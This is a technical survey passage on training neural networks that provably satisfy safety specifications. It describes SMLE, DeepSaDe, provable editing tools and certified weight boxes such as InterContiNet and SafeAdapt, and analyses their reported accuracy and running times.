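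Oberman shows with a one-dimensional example that the weight can be much more likely to be unsafe early in training than at equilibrium. The loss is $\theta^2/2$, training starts at 10, and weights between 4 and 6 are unsafe. At equilibrium, the probability of being in this interval is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. But the weight has to cross the interval on its way from 10 to 0, and at time $\log 2$ about 75% of runs are inside it. The earlier example with the gap behaves the same way. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the equilibrium probability of an unsafe weight is about $10^{-12}$, but at time 0.35 more than 99.9% of runs are unsafe.

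Two extra conditions tighten the bound. The first is that the starting distribution is nowhere more than $M$ times as dense as the equilibrium distribution, in which case $p_t \le M p_\infty$ at all times. This doesn't help for a fixed starting point, where $M$ is infinite. For a Gaussian start half as wide as a Gaussian equilibrium, $M$ is $2^d$, so it helps only when $p_\infty$ is below $2^{-d}$. The second condition concerns the shape of the unsafe region. For a quadratic loss in many dimensions, equilibrium weights concentrate in a thin shell around the minimum. Oberman proves that the probability of being in a ball around the centre of the shell converges to its equilibrium value twice as fast as the general bound guarantees. The probability of being in a slice of the shell does not converge this fast, because weights can drift along the shell into the slice without climbing a barrier.

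This suggests using an exploration budget's unsafe steps early. A budget that runs out before the burn-in ends may repeatedly send training back, as the budget of two did above. Violations after the burn-in should be rare if $p_\infty$ is small.

Whether $p_\infty$ is small depends on further assumptions. Oberman shows that it can shrink exponentially with the number of weights, but only if the noise is strong and the volume of the unsafe region doesn't grow too fast with dimension. Strong noise also raises the final loss, which for a quadratic loss averages $d\sigma^2/4$ above the minimum at equilibrium. With weak noise, $p_\infty$ is small only if unsafe weights have a loss well above the minimum. The curvature condition describes a late phase of training within one valley, although the bound on $p_t$ extends to some non-convex losses with a slower rate in place of $m$. The model also assumes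 that noise is equally strong in all directions, which isn't true of minibatch training.

The most important assumption for safety is that unsafe weights have a high loss. Oberman states that his argument doesn't cover failures that leave the loss low, and in the AI safety proposal that motivated his work, a separate guardrail has to catch them. Specifications for small input regions have the same problem, because a violation there may barely change the average error. Most of the ACAS Xu networks evidently had unsafe weights despite a low loss.

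## Experiments that correct the weights after each gradient step

The safe set of a whole network usually isn't convex, but for many specifications a slice of it is. Suppose a training program holds every layer fixed except the last. The output is then

$$y = Wz + b,$$

where $z$, the *embedding*, is the list of values that the last hidden layer passes on, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the output layer. For a given $z$, the output is linear in $W$ and $b$. A requirement such as "the first output stays below the second" therefore becomes a linear inequality on the weights. Finding the nearest weights that satisfy a list of such inequalities is a quadratic program (a squared distance to minimise under linear constraints), which standard solvers handle quickly. If two layers can change at once, the output contains products of weights and the ReLUs may switch state, so the problem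 loses this simple form.

A safe output layer also always exists if the allowed set $Y$ is nonempty and the same for every input, because setting $W$ to 0 and $b$ to any point of $Y$ makes the network always return that point. Reaching safety is therefore a weak test of these methods, and how much accuracy the network keeps is a more informative one.

The specification still covers infinitely many inputs, each with its own embedding. SMLE and DeepSaDe, the two methods whose published experiments are described below, both enclose these embeddings in a box and make the output layer safe for every point in the box.

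### How SMLE corrects the output layer

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, build the box into the network. Two small auxiliary models, trained along with the rest, compute a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ for the embedding of each input. The network then clips the embedding to these bounds:

$$\bar z = \max\big(l(x), \min(u(x), z)\big), \qquad y = W\bar z + b.$$

Whatever the hidden layers compute, $\bar z$ lies in the box. To prove the network safe, a verifier can therefore ignore the hidden layers, however large, and check that for every allowed input, every point in the box meets the specification. This takes polynomial time if the bounds are linear in $x$ and the specification consists of linear inequalities. Like interval bound propagation, this check is sound but incomplete.

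Each round of correction starts with a search for a strong counterexample, which Francobaldi and Lombardi define as one that would take a large shift of the output to repair. For linear specifications, the solver looks for the input $x$ and the point $\bar z$ in its box that together give the largest total violation. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the largest violation is 0, the network is safe. Otherwise the program adds $\bar z$ to a short queue $C$, dropping the oldest entry if the queue is full, and solves

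$$\min_{W', b'} \|W' - W\|^2 + \|b' - b\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'\bar z + b' \in Y \ \text{ for every } \bar z \in C.$$

For example, let the embedding be a single number between 0 and 1, and let the output be $wz + b$ with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. The specification allows outputs from −0.1 to 0.5. The worst point is $z = 1$, where the output is 1, and the nearest weights that repair it are $w = 0.75$ and $b = -0.25$. The output at $z = 0$ is now −0.25, which is too low. If the queue holds both points, the next quadratic program returns $w = 0.6$ and $b = -0.1$, which keep every output within the allowed range.

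A queue with room for only one point drops $z = 1$ while the program corrects $z = 0$. Raising $b$ to −0.1 pushes the output at $z = 1$ back up to 0.65, the next correction undoes part of that, and $w$ approaches 0.6 without reaching it. A small safety margin in each correction would end the sequence. Francobaldi and Lombardi have not analysed in detail whether their procedure converges, so they limit the number of rounds. In their experiments, a queue of one was enough for linear specifications, and a queue of ten was enough for a harder specification about labels.

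The program runs one round after every gradient step. Once ordinary training has converged, it repeats the rounds without further gradient steps until the search finds no counterexample or the limit is reached. In *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, Francobaldi (2026) also begins with a phase of ordinary gradient descent.

Only the last phase produces a proof, so the guarantee covers the finished network and not each iterate. A single round repairs the counterexamples in the queue, but others may remain, and the next gradient step changes the weights and the bounds again. If the last phase fails, the solver can still provide an upper limit on the violation. The formulations behind the proof allow for the solver's tolerances but not for floating-point errors, which Francobaldi and Lombardi leave to future work.

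### Accuracy and running time with SMLE

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on three benchmarks:

- **Synthetic regression.** Nine tasks ask the network to predict powers of the sum of its inputs, each under six randomly generated sets of linear constraints. These constraints cover only part of the input space, so a selector sends all other inputs past the clipping to a separate output layer.
- **Forecasting.** For each of 25 real time series, the network predicts the next four values from the previous eight. The specification limits the jump between consecutive predictions to a level taken from the series itself, such as the 90th percentile of its past jumps.
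- **Multi-label classification.** On five datasets, the network attaches several labels to each example and must never combine certain pairs of labels that rarely occur together.

The experiments compared SMLE with two simpler approaches. *Preprocessing* corrects the training labels to meet the specification and then trains as usual. *Postprocessing* trains as usual and moves each prediction to the nearest allowed one when the network is in use. An *oracle* applies the same correction to the true answers, which gives the best accuracy any safe predictor could reach.

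The oracle's accuracy roughly shows how much accuracy is lost to the specification itself. On the synthetic tasks, it falls steadily as the constraints become harder, so much of the loss there would occur under any method. On the forecasting tasks, the oracle stays near the maximum apart from a few outliers, and all the trained models come close to it, with an average $R^2$ above 0.95 ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean). The specification therefore causes almost no loss of accuracy on these tasks, and the loose verifier and the corrections cause little more.

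SMLE's accuracy was close to its competitors' in most comparisons and higher in some of the classification ones, although Francobaldi and Lombardi describe it as slightly lower overall. Every SMLE model fully satisfied its specification. Preprocessing was more accurate than the oracle on the hardest synthetic constraints, which is possible only for a model that violates them. It violated them on almost 20% of test examples on average and on more than 50% in the worst cases. Postprocessing was safe but slow, because on the classification tasks it has to solve an NP-hard problem for each prediction. It took up to $2^{13}$ (about 8,000) times as long per prediction as the preprocessed network, while SMLE took about twice as long.

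These comparisons don't isolate the effect of correcting weights during training. Francobaldi and Lombardi also trained SMLE on corrected labels, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels. In their ablations, they varied the size and type of the network and the auxiliary models, with little effect on accuracy, but they didn't vary when the weights were corrected. A network trained without corrections and projected once at the end might do as well, or much worse. The extended version of the paper, *SMLE* (2024), suggests replacing the corrections during training with ordinary adversarial training (training on deliberately difficult inputs) to save computation.

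The conference paper gives no training times and describes the computational overhead only as noticeable but manageable, but Francobaldi timed the search for a single counterexample, which training repeats after every gradient step. The search time depended on the auxiliary models, not on the size of the hidden layers, and the search always finished within its 300-second limit. An exact search, which has to take the hidden layers into account, ran out of time on larger networks, even though the largest had only 80 hidden units. These timeouts were probably due as much to the general-purpose solver as to the difficulty of exact verification, since Reluplex could check ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs.

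The speed comes from the loose box, and ordinary training makes the box looser. Clipping hurts accuracy, so gradient descent pushes the two bounds apart until the hidden layers can operate freely between them. Francobaldi measured the effect on one synthetic task, training networks without any specification and then checking them against ten. About 15% of the counterexamples were false, meaning that the real network behaved safely on those inputs. When training included the best penalties on the size of the box, fewer than 2% were false, and the validation loss followed much the same course.

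### DeepSaDe

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) leaves the network mostly unchanged and recomputes the box at every step with interval bound propagation. If a specification mentions an input, such as a household's income, an extra connection copies that input directly to the output layer.

DeepSaDe builds on SaDe (Satisfiability Descent), an earlier method by the same researchers for linear models. SaDe replaces the gradient step with a MaxSMT problem, in which a solver must satisfy all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can. The hard constraints state the specification for every allowed input. The soft constraints are conditions for fitting the current batch of examples, such as predicting within a given error of each label. The solver searches only a small region near the current weights, on the side where the gradient indicates a lower loss, so its answer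 resembles a gradient step. For a whole neural network, the soft constraints become too non-linear for current solvers, so DeepSaDe uses MaxSMT only for the output layer and gradient descent for the others.

Before training, the solver sets the output layer to safe weights. At each step, the program tries several step lengths along the gradient of the output layer, longest first, and accepts the first that passes the safety check. It calls MaxSMT, which is slower, only if every candidate fails. If MaxSMT finds no solution either, the program flips the signs of the gradient at random for the next attempt, so that training doesn't stay stuck at the boundary of the safe region. Once it has a safe output layer, the program takes an ordinary gradient step on the earlier layers.

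That last step breaks the guarantee. Suppose the output is $0.5z$, the embedding $z$ is at most 1, and the limit on the output is 0.5. If the gradient step raises the bound on $z$ to 1.1, the output may reach 0.55. Training therefore alternates between a certified network and one without a guarantee, and not every update is feasible. The program evaluates each certified network before the earlier layers move and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If training stops early, the stored copy is still safe, but the latest weights may not be.

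Goyal and colleagues tested five tasks. The network had to:

- predict household expenses that add up to less than the household's income, with less than 5% of income spent on going out;
- deny a loan to anyone with a low salary and no credit history;
- classify every Beatles song as rock or pop;
- identify the digits in four images, with labels that add up to more than 10;
- predict a person's order of preference for four kinds of sushi, as a consistent ranking.

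The baselines were penalty methods and, for the last two tasks, an unconstrained network. In the table, "all right" is the share of examples with every label correct, and "single" is the share of individual labels that are correct.

| Task | Method | Prediction quality | Predictions that meet the constraint | Training time | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | DeepSaDe | squared error 38.4 | 100% | 28 hours | 5 |
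| | Penalty | squared error 30.5 | 93.5% | 4 minutes | 10 |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 80.0% | 100% | 7 minutes | 50 |
| | Semantic loss (penalty) | 80.2% | 100% | 45 seconds | 400 |
| | Fuzzy logic (penalty) | 80.0% | 100% | 45 seconds | 400 |
| Music | DeepSaDe | 80.1% | 100% | 1.8 hours | 50 |
| | Semantic loss (penalty) | 82.5% | 99.97% | 1.7 minutes | 300 |
| | Fuzzy logic (penalty) | 76.5% | 99.97% | 3.3 minutes | 300 |
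| Digits | DeepSaDe | 6.6% all right, 78.5% single | 100% | 63 hours | 60 |
| | Unconstrained | 23.9% all right, 85.8% single | 88% | 54 minutes | 40 |
| Sushi | DeepSaDe | 11.1% all right, 67.2% single | 100% | 4.9 hours | 40 |
| | Unconstrained | 0.01% all right, 75.7% single | 0.04% | 48 seconds | 40 |
| | Semantic loss (penalty) | 4.1% all right, 63.2% single | 100% | 5 minutes | 40 |

Goyal and colleagues put the slowdown at between 10 and 500 times, but DeepSaDe often ran for fewer epochs (passes through the training data). On the loan task, it took about 10 times as long in total and about 80 times as long per epoch. They argue that a week of training is acceptable for a network that has to be safe, and suggest reducing the training time with faster, incomplete solvers and tighter bounds.

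The accuracy loss varies widely. It is negligible for loans, and for music the differences are not statistically significant. On the expenses task, the squared error is about a quarter higher than with a penalty. Most of the training data there work against the specification, since 35,317 of the 41,417 examples violate at least one constraint. (The accuracy figures count only examples whose true label meets the constraint.)

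The digits task is more informative about training, because none of its examples violates the constraint. A network that labelled every example correctly would also be safe on all of them, yet the share of fully correct answers fell from 23.9% to 6.6%. The specification also applies to inputs outside the dataset, which may explain part of the drop in a network of this size. The more likely causes are the loose verifier, which requires the output layer to be safe for every embedding within wide interval bounds, and the search for safe weights, which is confined to a small region at each step. The experiment can't separate their effects.

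On the sushi task, the constrained network got fewer individual labels right than the unconstrained one but more whole rankings. The unconstrained network almost never produced a consistent ranking, so it almost never got a whole ranking right. The constraint added useful knowledge about the answer here. A strong penalty also made the test rankings consistent, but it was less accurate than DeepSaDe on every measure.

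For the first three tasks, Goyal and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to search for counterexamples near each data point. They scaled every input to the range 0 to 1 and let it change by at most 0.1. On the music task, the networks trained with penalties met the constraint on 99.97% of examples, but Marabou found a nearby counterexample for 42% of examples with one penalty and 29% with the other. On the expenses task, it found one for 97% of examples. Networks trained with DeepSaDe and with a penalty therefore differ in safety, which partly explains the penalty's lower loss.

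### Changing more than the output layer

Correcting only the output layer can fail badly when a specification compares two inputs, for example by requiring similar outputs for similar inputs. SMLE's verification leaves out the hidden layers, so it must cover the case where two nearly identical inputs land at opposite corners of their boxes. If the embedding is a single number in $[0,1]$ and the two outputs may differ by at most 0.1, the output weight can be at most 0.1 in absolute value, so the output varies by at most 0.1 over all inputs. In preliminary experiments, Francobaldi saw the output layer collapse into an almost constant function.

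Francobaldi's remedy is to let the correction change the auxiliary bounds as well. This adds products of variables and more whole-number variables to the exact problem, which he found intractable to solve to optimality. The revised method instead trains with a penalty whose weight rises with the violation, like a Lagrange multiplier, and leaves separate corrections to the final phase. He says this also speeds up convergence by reducing the zig-zag of projected descent, in which gradient steps and corrections pull the weights back and forth.

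Provable editing tools can correct several layers exactly, but they restrict the change in another way. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, NeurIPS 2025) describes a technique that its tool, ProGrad, shares with the earlier APRNN. The technique can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, but every ReLU must keep its state on the inputs in question. Under these conditions, no two free weights multiply each other and the constraints are linear in the free parameters, so a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies them. Because this excludes solutions that require a ReLU to switch, the program may make a larger change than necessary or find no solution.

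APRNN and a later tool, PREPARED, constrain a network's outputs, either at individual inputs or over whole polytopes (regions bounded by flat faces). ProGrad constrains how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, but only at a finite list of inputs, so its guarantee does not cover the points between them.

In their smallest experiment, Tao and Thakur trained a four-layer network to approximate a curve whose slope had to stay within set bounds. After training with a penalty, the slope violated the bounds at 4.3% of the points. One edit took 10 seconds and removed every violation at the sample points. The output error also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.000015, but the edit minimised the error as well as enforcing the bounds, so this doesn't show that the constraint improved the fit. On ResNet152, a large image classifier, they constrained which parts of each image the network relied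 on. With 100 images, the edit took 22 minutes and lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 78.1%. With 1,000 images and a looser tolerance, it took almost four hours and accuracy fell to 77.4%.

Kheterpal and Jeannin proposed using PRDNN and APRNN for corrections during training. Tao and Thakur apply ProGrad after training, and Francobaldi classes the technique behind PRDNN among methods that repair a trained network. A low accuracy loss after one edit doesn't show what happens when training alternates between gradient steps and edits. At 10 seconds per edit, editing after each of 10,000 gradient steps would also take about 28 hours, even for the small network.

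SMLE and DeepSaDe combine gradient descent with corrections, but they correct only the output layer. The hidden layers follow the gradient and never have to satisfy the specification on their own. For linear specifications, the safe output layers at each step form a convex set with the hidden layers fixed, so this set has none of the gaps that can trap projected descent. A method that restricts all layers doesn't leave the hidden layers free to follow the gradient, so SMLE's small accuracy losses are weak evidence about how such a method would perform.

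Neither conference paper plots the loss of a corrected run against that of an unconstrained run at each step, so they also leave open whether corrections slow convergence. They don't answer Kheterpal and Jeannin's question about momentum either. Francobaldi trained the forecasting and classification models with Adam, which uses momentum, but his ablations don't compare runs with and without resetting the momentum after a correction. Measuring how keeping a whole network safe affects convergence and final loss requires an experiment that restricts every layer at every step, for instance by projecting all the weights onto a certified box.

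## Experiments that confine training to a certified region of weights

One way to restrict every layer at every step is to verify a whole region of weights once and then keep training inside it. The region is usually a *certified box*, which gives each weight a range such that every network within the ranges is provably safe. After each gradient step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. Because the ranges are independent, this clipping is an exact projection onto the box, which is a convex set, and it takes a couple of comparisons per weight. Every iterate is therefore safe without running the verifier again.

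On a convex set, projected descent has the same worst-case rate as unconstrained descent, so any lasting increase in loss should come from the weights the box excludes. In the earlier example, the network computes $a\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - b\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and its output must stay between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$ for inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose training starts at $a = b = 2$. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can bound the output over ranges of weights as well as ranges of inputs. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 1.75 and 2.25, the output at a given $x$ lies between $-\frac{x}{2}$ and $\frac{x}{2}$, so the whole box is safe. At the corner where $a = 2.25$ and $b = 1.75$, the network has a slope of $\frac12$, the best safe slope, so in this case the box doesn't raise the final loss.

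Clipping at every step can also give a lower loss than clipping once at the end. Suppose the loss is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$, training starts at $(0,0)$, and the box caps $\theta_1$ at 0.5 and $\theta_2$ at 2. Training without the box ends at $(1,1)$, and clipping that point gives $(0.5, 1)$, with a loss of 0.25. If the program clips after every step, $\theta_1$ stops at 0.5 but $\theta_2$ keeps rising to 1.5, which compensates for the cap on $\theta_1$ and brings the loss to 0.

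### Nested boxes in InterContiNet

Most experiments with certified boxes come from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. The specification is a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues gave every task a box inside the previous task's box in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022). Their algorithm, InterContiNet, trains the network on each new task in two phases.

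The first phase moves the centre of the box by ordinary gradient descent. The program writes each weight as

$$W = W^* + \tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon^*,$$

where $W^*$ and $\varepsilon^*$ are the centre and half-width of the old range, and trains $\mu$ instead of $W$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its range and the program has nothing to clip. But $\tanh$ flattens towards its limits. Nine tenths of the way to the edge, a small gradient step moves the weight only 3.6% as far as the same gradient would at the centre. This slows convergence near the boundary in a way that clipping doesn't.

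In the second phase, the centres stay fixed. Each half-width starts at the largest value that fits inside the old box. Gradient descent then shrinks the half-widths to lower a bound on the worst loss for any weights in the box. For each example, the bound uses the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class. Shrinking stops when the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. On FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, so a fraction of 95% guaranteed at least 90.5% on that task's training examples for the rest of training.

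Wołczyk and colleagues split the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs into five tasks of two classes each, and used three settings. In *task-incremental* learning, the network is given the task each example belongs to. In *domain-incremental* learning, it isn't given the task, but every task uses the same two output labels. In *class-incremental* learning, it has to distinguish all ten classes. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks after training, in percent. The "best soft method" is the most accurate of several methods that use a penalty to discourage forgetting.

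| Data and setting | Plain gradient descent | Best soft method | InterContiNet | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, domain | 64.6 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, class | 19.0 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 64.7 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.2 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 15.6 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

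These averages combine how well the network remembers old tasks with how well it learns new ones, so they are a poor measure of how much a box hampers learning. Plain gradient descent scored 19.0% on the class-incremental digits, which is about the average of 95% on the last task and 0% on the other four. It learned the new digits well and forgot the rest. A boxed network could reach a higher average while learning each new task worse.

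Wołczyk and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the current task, using FashionMNIST, and found that it fell as they raised the certified fraction. Actual accuracy was much higher than the guarantee. With a fraction of only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. On CIFAR-10 they set the fraction to 10% in all three settings. Guessing on a two-way question gives about 50% accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 results came with almost no guarantee.

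A successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), uses a second network to generate the weight ranges. Its guarantee holds only while a penalty keeps that network from drifting, so training does not enforce a hard constraint at every step.

### Searching for a large box

InterContiNet accepts any box that passes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest one. Let $\varphi(\theta, x, y)$ score the network's answer on an example, with low scores being good (for instance, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set $T$ of weights that contains the current weights and satisfies

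$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

If the current weights meet the limit, they form such a set on their own, but training confined to it could never change them. A *maximal* locally invariant domain is the largest by some measure of size, such as volume. A large domain is desirable because, by the inequality from the first section, enlarging a set can never raise the lowest loss within it.

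Finding the largest set of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes. They pass the weight ranges through the network with IBP, which takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the ends of the ranges, so gradient ascent can widen the box. The search looks for a saddle point of

$$|T| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \varphi_{\text{IBP}}(T, x_i, y_i)\Big),$$

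where $|T|$ is the size of the box and $\varphi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst score that IBP allows. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ works as in the earlier example, so intermediate boxes may violate the constraint and the program has to certify a box before using it. The search uses the probability assigned to the right class, because accuracy itself changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The certificate uses true accuracy.

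A finite sample can't settle an average over all possible inputs, so the certificate also needs a margin. For an error rate of at most $\delta$ with confidence $1-\beta$, Hoeffding's inequality (a limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray) requires the certified error on $N$ examples to be at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

At 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 with 10,000. The inequality assumes that the examples weren't used to choose the box. If the program certifies 100 boxes on the same 1,000 examples and then picks one, the margin must be 6.8 points. The guarantee covers average accuracy with high probability, while a specification like those of ACAS Xu is much stronger because it has to hold for every input in a region.

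### Why the largest box was not the most useful

In one search plotted by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the second task came early. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares two boxes only when one contains the other. A later box may not contain an earlier one, because some ranges narrow during the search while others widen. Suppose the new task has the loss $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$. If a box lets $\theta_1$ range from 0 to 0.5 and $\theta_2$ from 0 to 1, the lowest loss in it is 0.25. If the upper limits are instead 0.1 and 10, the box has twice the area, but its lowest loss is 0.81. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suspect that their search does something similar, widening the ranges of weights that have little influence on the output while the decisive weights stay almost fixed.

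The remedy is to save a box every few iterations, certify each one, and let training use whichever is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the current batch. Every iterate is still safe. But the union of overlapping boxes usually isn't convex, so the convergence bound for convex sets no longer applies once training can switch between them.

Another remedy is to freeze some of the weights. A frozen weight adds no width to the output bounds, which leaves room for wider ranges on the others. On class-incremental MNIST, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the program used a little data from that task to estimate which weights mattered for learning it and froze the other 82.5%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points across the 15 runs. Without any data from the second task,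 freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task gave 39%.

I put more weight on that 20% than on any of the averages over tasks. In InterContiNet's version of this setting, which used a different network, plain gradient descent apparently learned the latest pair of digits to about 95% accuracy. A certified box can evidently keep a network from learning most of what it otherwise would, and the choice of box accounts for much of the loss.

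### Accuracy and running time on later tasks

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their boxes with plain gradient descent, InterContiNet and two soft methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting (LwF). EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF penalises changes to the old network's outputs. The researchers present the accuracies as plots, averaged over 100 runs on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10.

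On task-incremental MNIST, every continual-learning method learned the new tasks without forgetting the old ones. In the two harder settings, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The boxed network was competitive with the soft methods in both, and in the domain-incremental setting it forgot less of the first task than they did. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving the weights almost no room to change.

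The CIFAR-10 experiment used ResNet18, a standard image classifier. After the first task, only the classification layer on top could change. In the domain-incremental setting, the boxed network was consistently more accurate than the baselines, although its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved. All methods performed poorly in the class-incremental setting. Because the other layers were frozen, these results don't show how a box around all the layers would perform.

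Access to old data makes the method more flexible. If accuracy on the new task stays below a target, the program uses stored examples of the earlier tasks to compute a new box around the current weights. Training can then move through a series of boxes instead of staying in the first. With 15,000 stored examples, this outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data, on class-incremental MNIST.

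Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also timed two MNIST tasks, averaged over 50 runs. Plain gradient descent took 16.1 seconds, their method 43.2 and InterContiNet 70.1. Computing the box took 12.9 of their method's 27.1 extra seconds, a little under half, although they attribute most of the extra time to it. Clipping takes little compute, so the rest may come largely from choosing among the saved boxes. InterContiNet spent 51.8 seconds on its boxes, although Wołczyk and colleagues had expected that phase to be a small part of training.

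### Fine-tuning on top of language models

The same researchers tested boxes on text classification. A language model turned each text into an embedding, and a single linear layer classified the embedding. The layer first learned to detect hate speech on the Jigsaw dataset. The program then computed a box that protected its accuracy on Jigsaw and trained the layer on one of five other hate-speech datasets. A second experiment started with English sentiment analysis and then moved to other languages.

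Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly below the baseline inside the box and sometimes matched or exceeded it, and the certificates guaranteed a substantial share of the original accuracy. The comparison with the baseline is weak, however, because the hate-speech plots use one baseline, built on the embedding model M2-BERT, for all five embedding models. A boxed classifier can beat that baseline simply by having better embeddings.

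A single linear layer is also the easiest case for the verifier. With the embedding fixed, IBP gives the exact worst case for each example, because every class has its own weights. The only looseness comes from averaging these worst cases across examples, since the weights that are worst for one example may be harmless for another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, but these experiments kept the language models' own weights fixed and certified only the last layer.

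### SafeAdapt

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply certified boxes to reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* network learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. They train a policy on one task, compute a box around it (which they call a Rashomon set), and then retrain it on a second task while requiring it to remain safe on the first.

An engineer supplies a function that marks every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The program lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, and the policy's highest-ranked action must be safe in each. The tasks have finitely many states, so the list is complete and the guarantee needs no statistical margin.

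The highest-ranked action changes abruptly as the weights change, so the search for a box uses a smooth surrogate, the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. Suppose a state has $M$ safe actions, and their total probability exceeds

$$\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(1+M)$. The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the highest-ranked action must be safe. To cover every state, the program uses the lowest total probability of safe actions in any state and the largest $M$.

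The test is sound but incomplete, because some safe policies fail it. A policy that gives its one safe action 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75% is safe but falls short of the 50% threshold. Below the threshold, raising the surrogate can make a safe policy unsafe, so a penalty that only rewards a higher surrogate could push the policy in the wrong direction. For example, a policy might give two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and one unsafe action 0.40. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most likely.

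The box extends a distance $\alpha_i$ either side of each original weight, and the search maximises $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$, the logarithm of its volume up to a constant. Retraining uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and clips the policy's weights after each gradient step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\hat\theta,\ \theta_{\text{source}} - \alpha,\ \theta_{\text{source}} + \alpha\big).$$

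Here $\hat\theta$ is the result of the gradient step and $\theta_{\text{source}}$ the original weights.

Anisimov and colleagues ran experiments in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The table gives their reported averages over 10 runs.

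| Environment | Method | Reward on new task | Share of listed states where the policy is safe (old task) | Share of safe episodes (old task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unconstrained PPO | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| | EWC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained PPO | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
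| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | Unconstrained PPO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| | EWC | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| | SafeAdapt | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the two smaller grids, the box did not reduce final reward, but these tasks may have been easy to learn inside a box. Frozen Lake's input includes a task indicator. If the indicator is 0 on the first task, the weights attached to it have no effect there, so training can change them to alter behavior on the second. Poisoned Apple has no indicator, but the original policy already collected every safe apple on the new task, so retraining had less to change.

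The drop on the 8×8 grid appears to come from one run failing completely, rather than from every policy getting slightly worse. An episode earns either 0 or 1, and the reported mean of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.33 are consistent with seven successes and one failure in eight runs, although the stated number of runs is ten. Either number is too small to estimate how often a box rules out a solution.

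Convergence speed is harder to judge because Anisimov and colleagues report neither learning curves nor the time needed to compute the box. Their program checked for early stopping only once every 20,480 steps, and training lasted at most 50,000 steps on Frozen Lake and 20,000 on Poisoned Apple. A run that learned twice as slowly could have produced the same final reward.

### Safe starts and narrow ranges

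A certified box needs a safe starting point, as do the level-constrained and log-barrier methods. To get one, Anisimov and colleagues follow their first round of PPO with supervised training on safe actions until the policy is safe in every listed state. A start that barely passes is of little use, because the weights can then move only slightly before the certificate fails.

In deep networks, IBP's bounds can also widen rapidly from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has 100 active units and every weight has a magnitude of 0.1. If the outputs of one layer are uncertain by 0.001, each unit in the next layer is uncertain by 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. Two layers later the uncertainty is 1. The search can keep the final bounds tight only by giving the early layers very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers can become effectively frozen, while the last layers remain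 fairly free. Training a deep network inside such a box may then achieve little more than correcting the output layer alone would.

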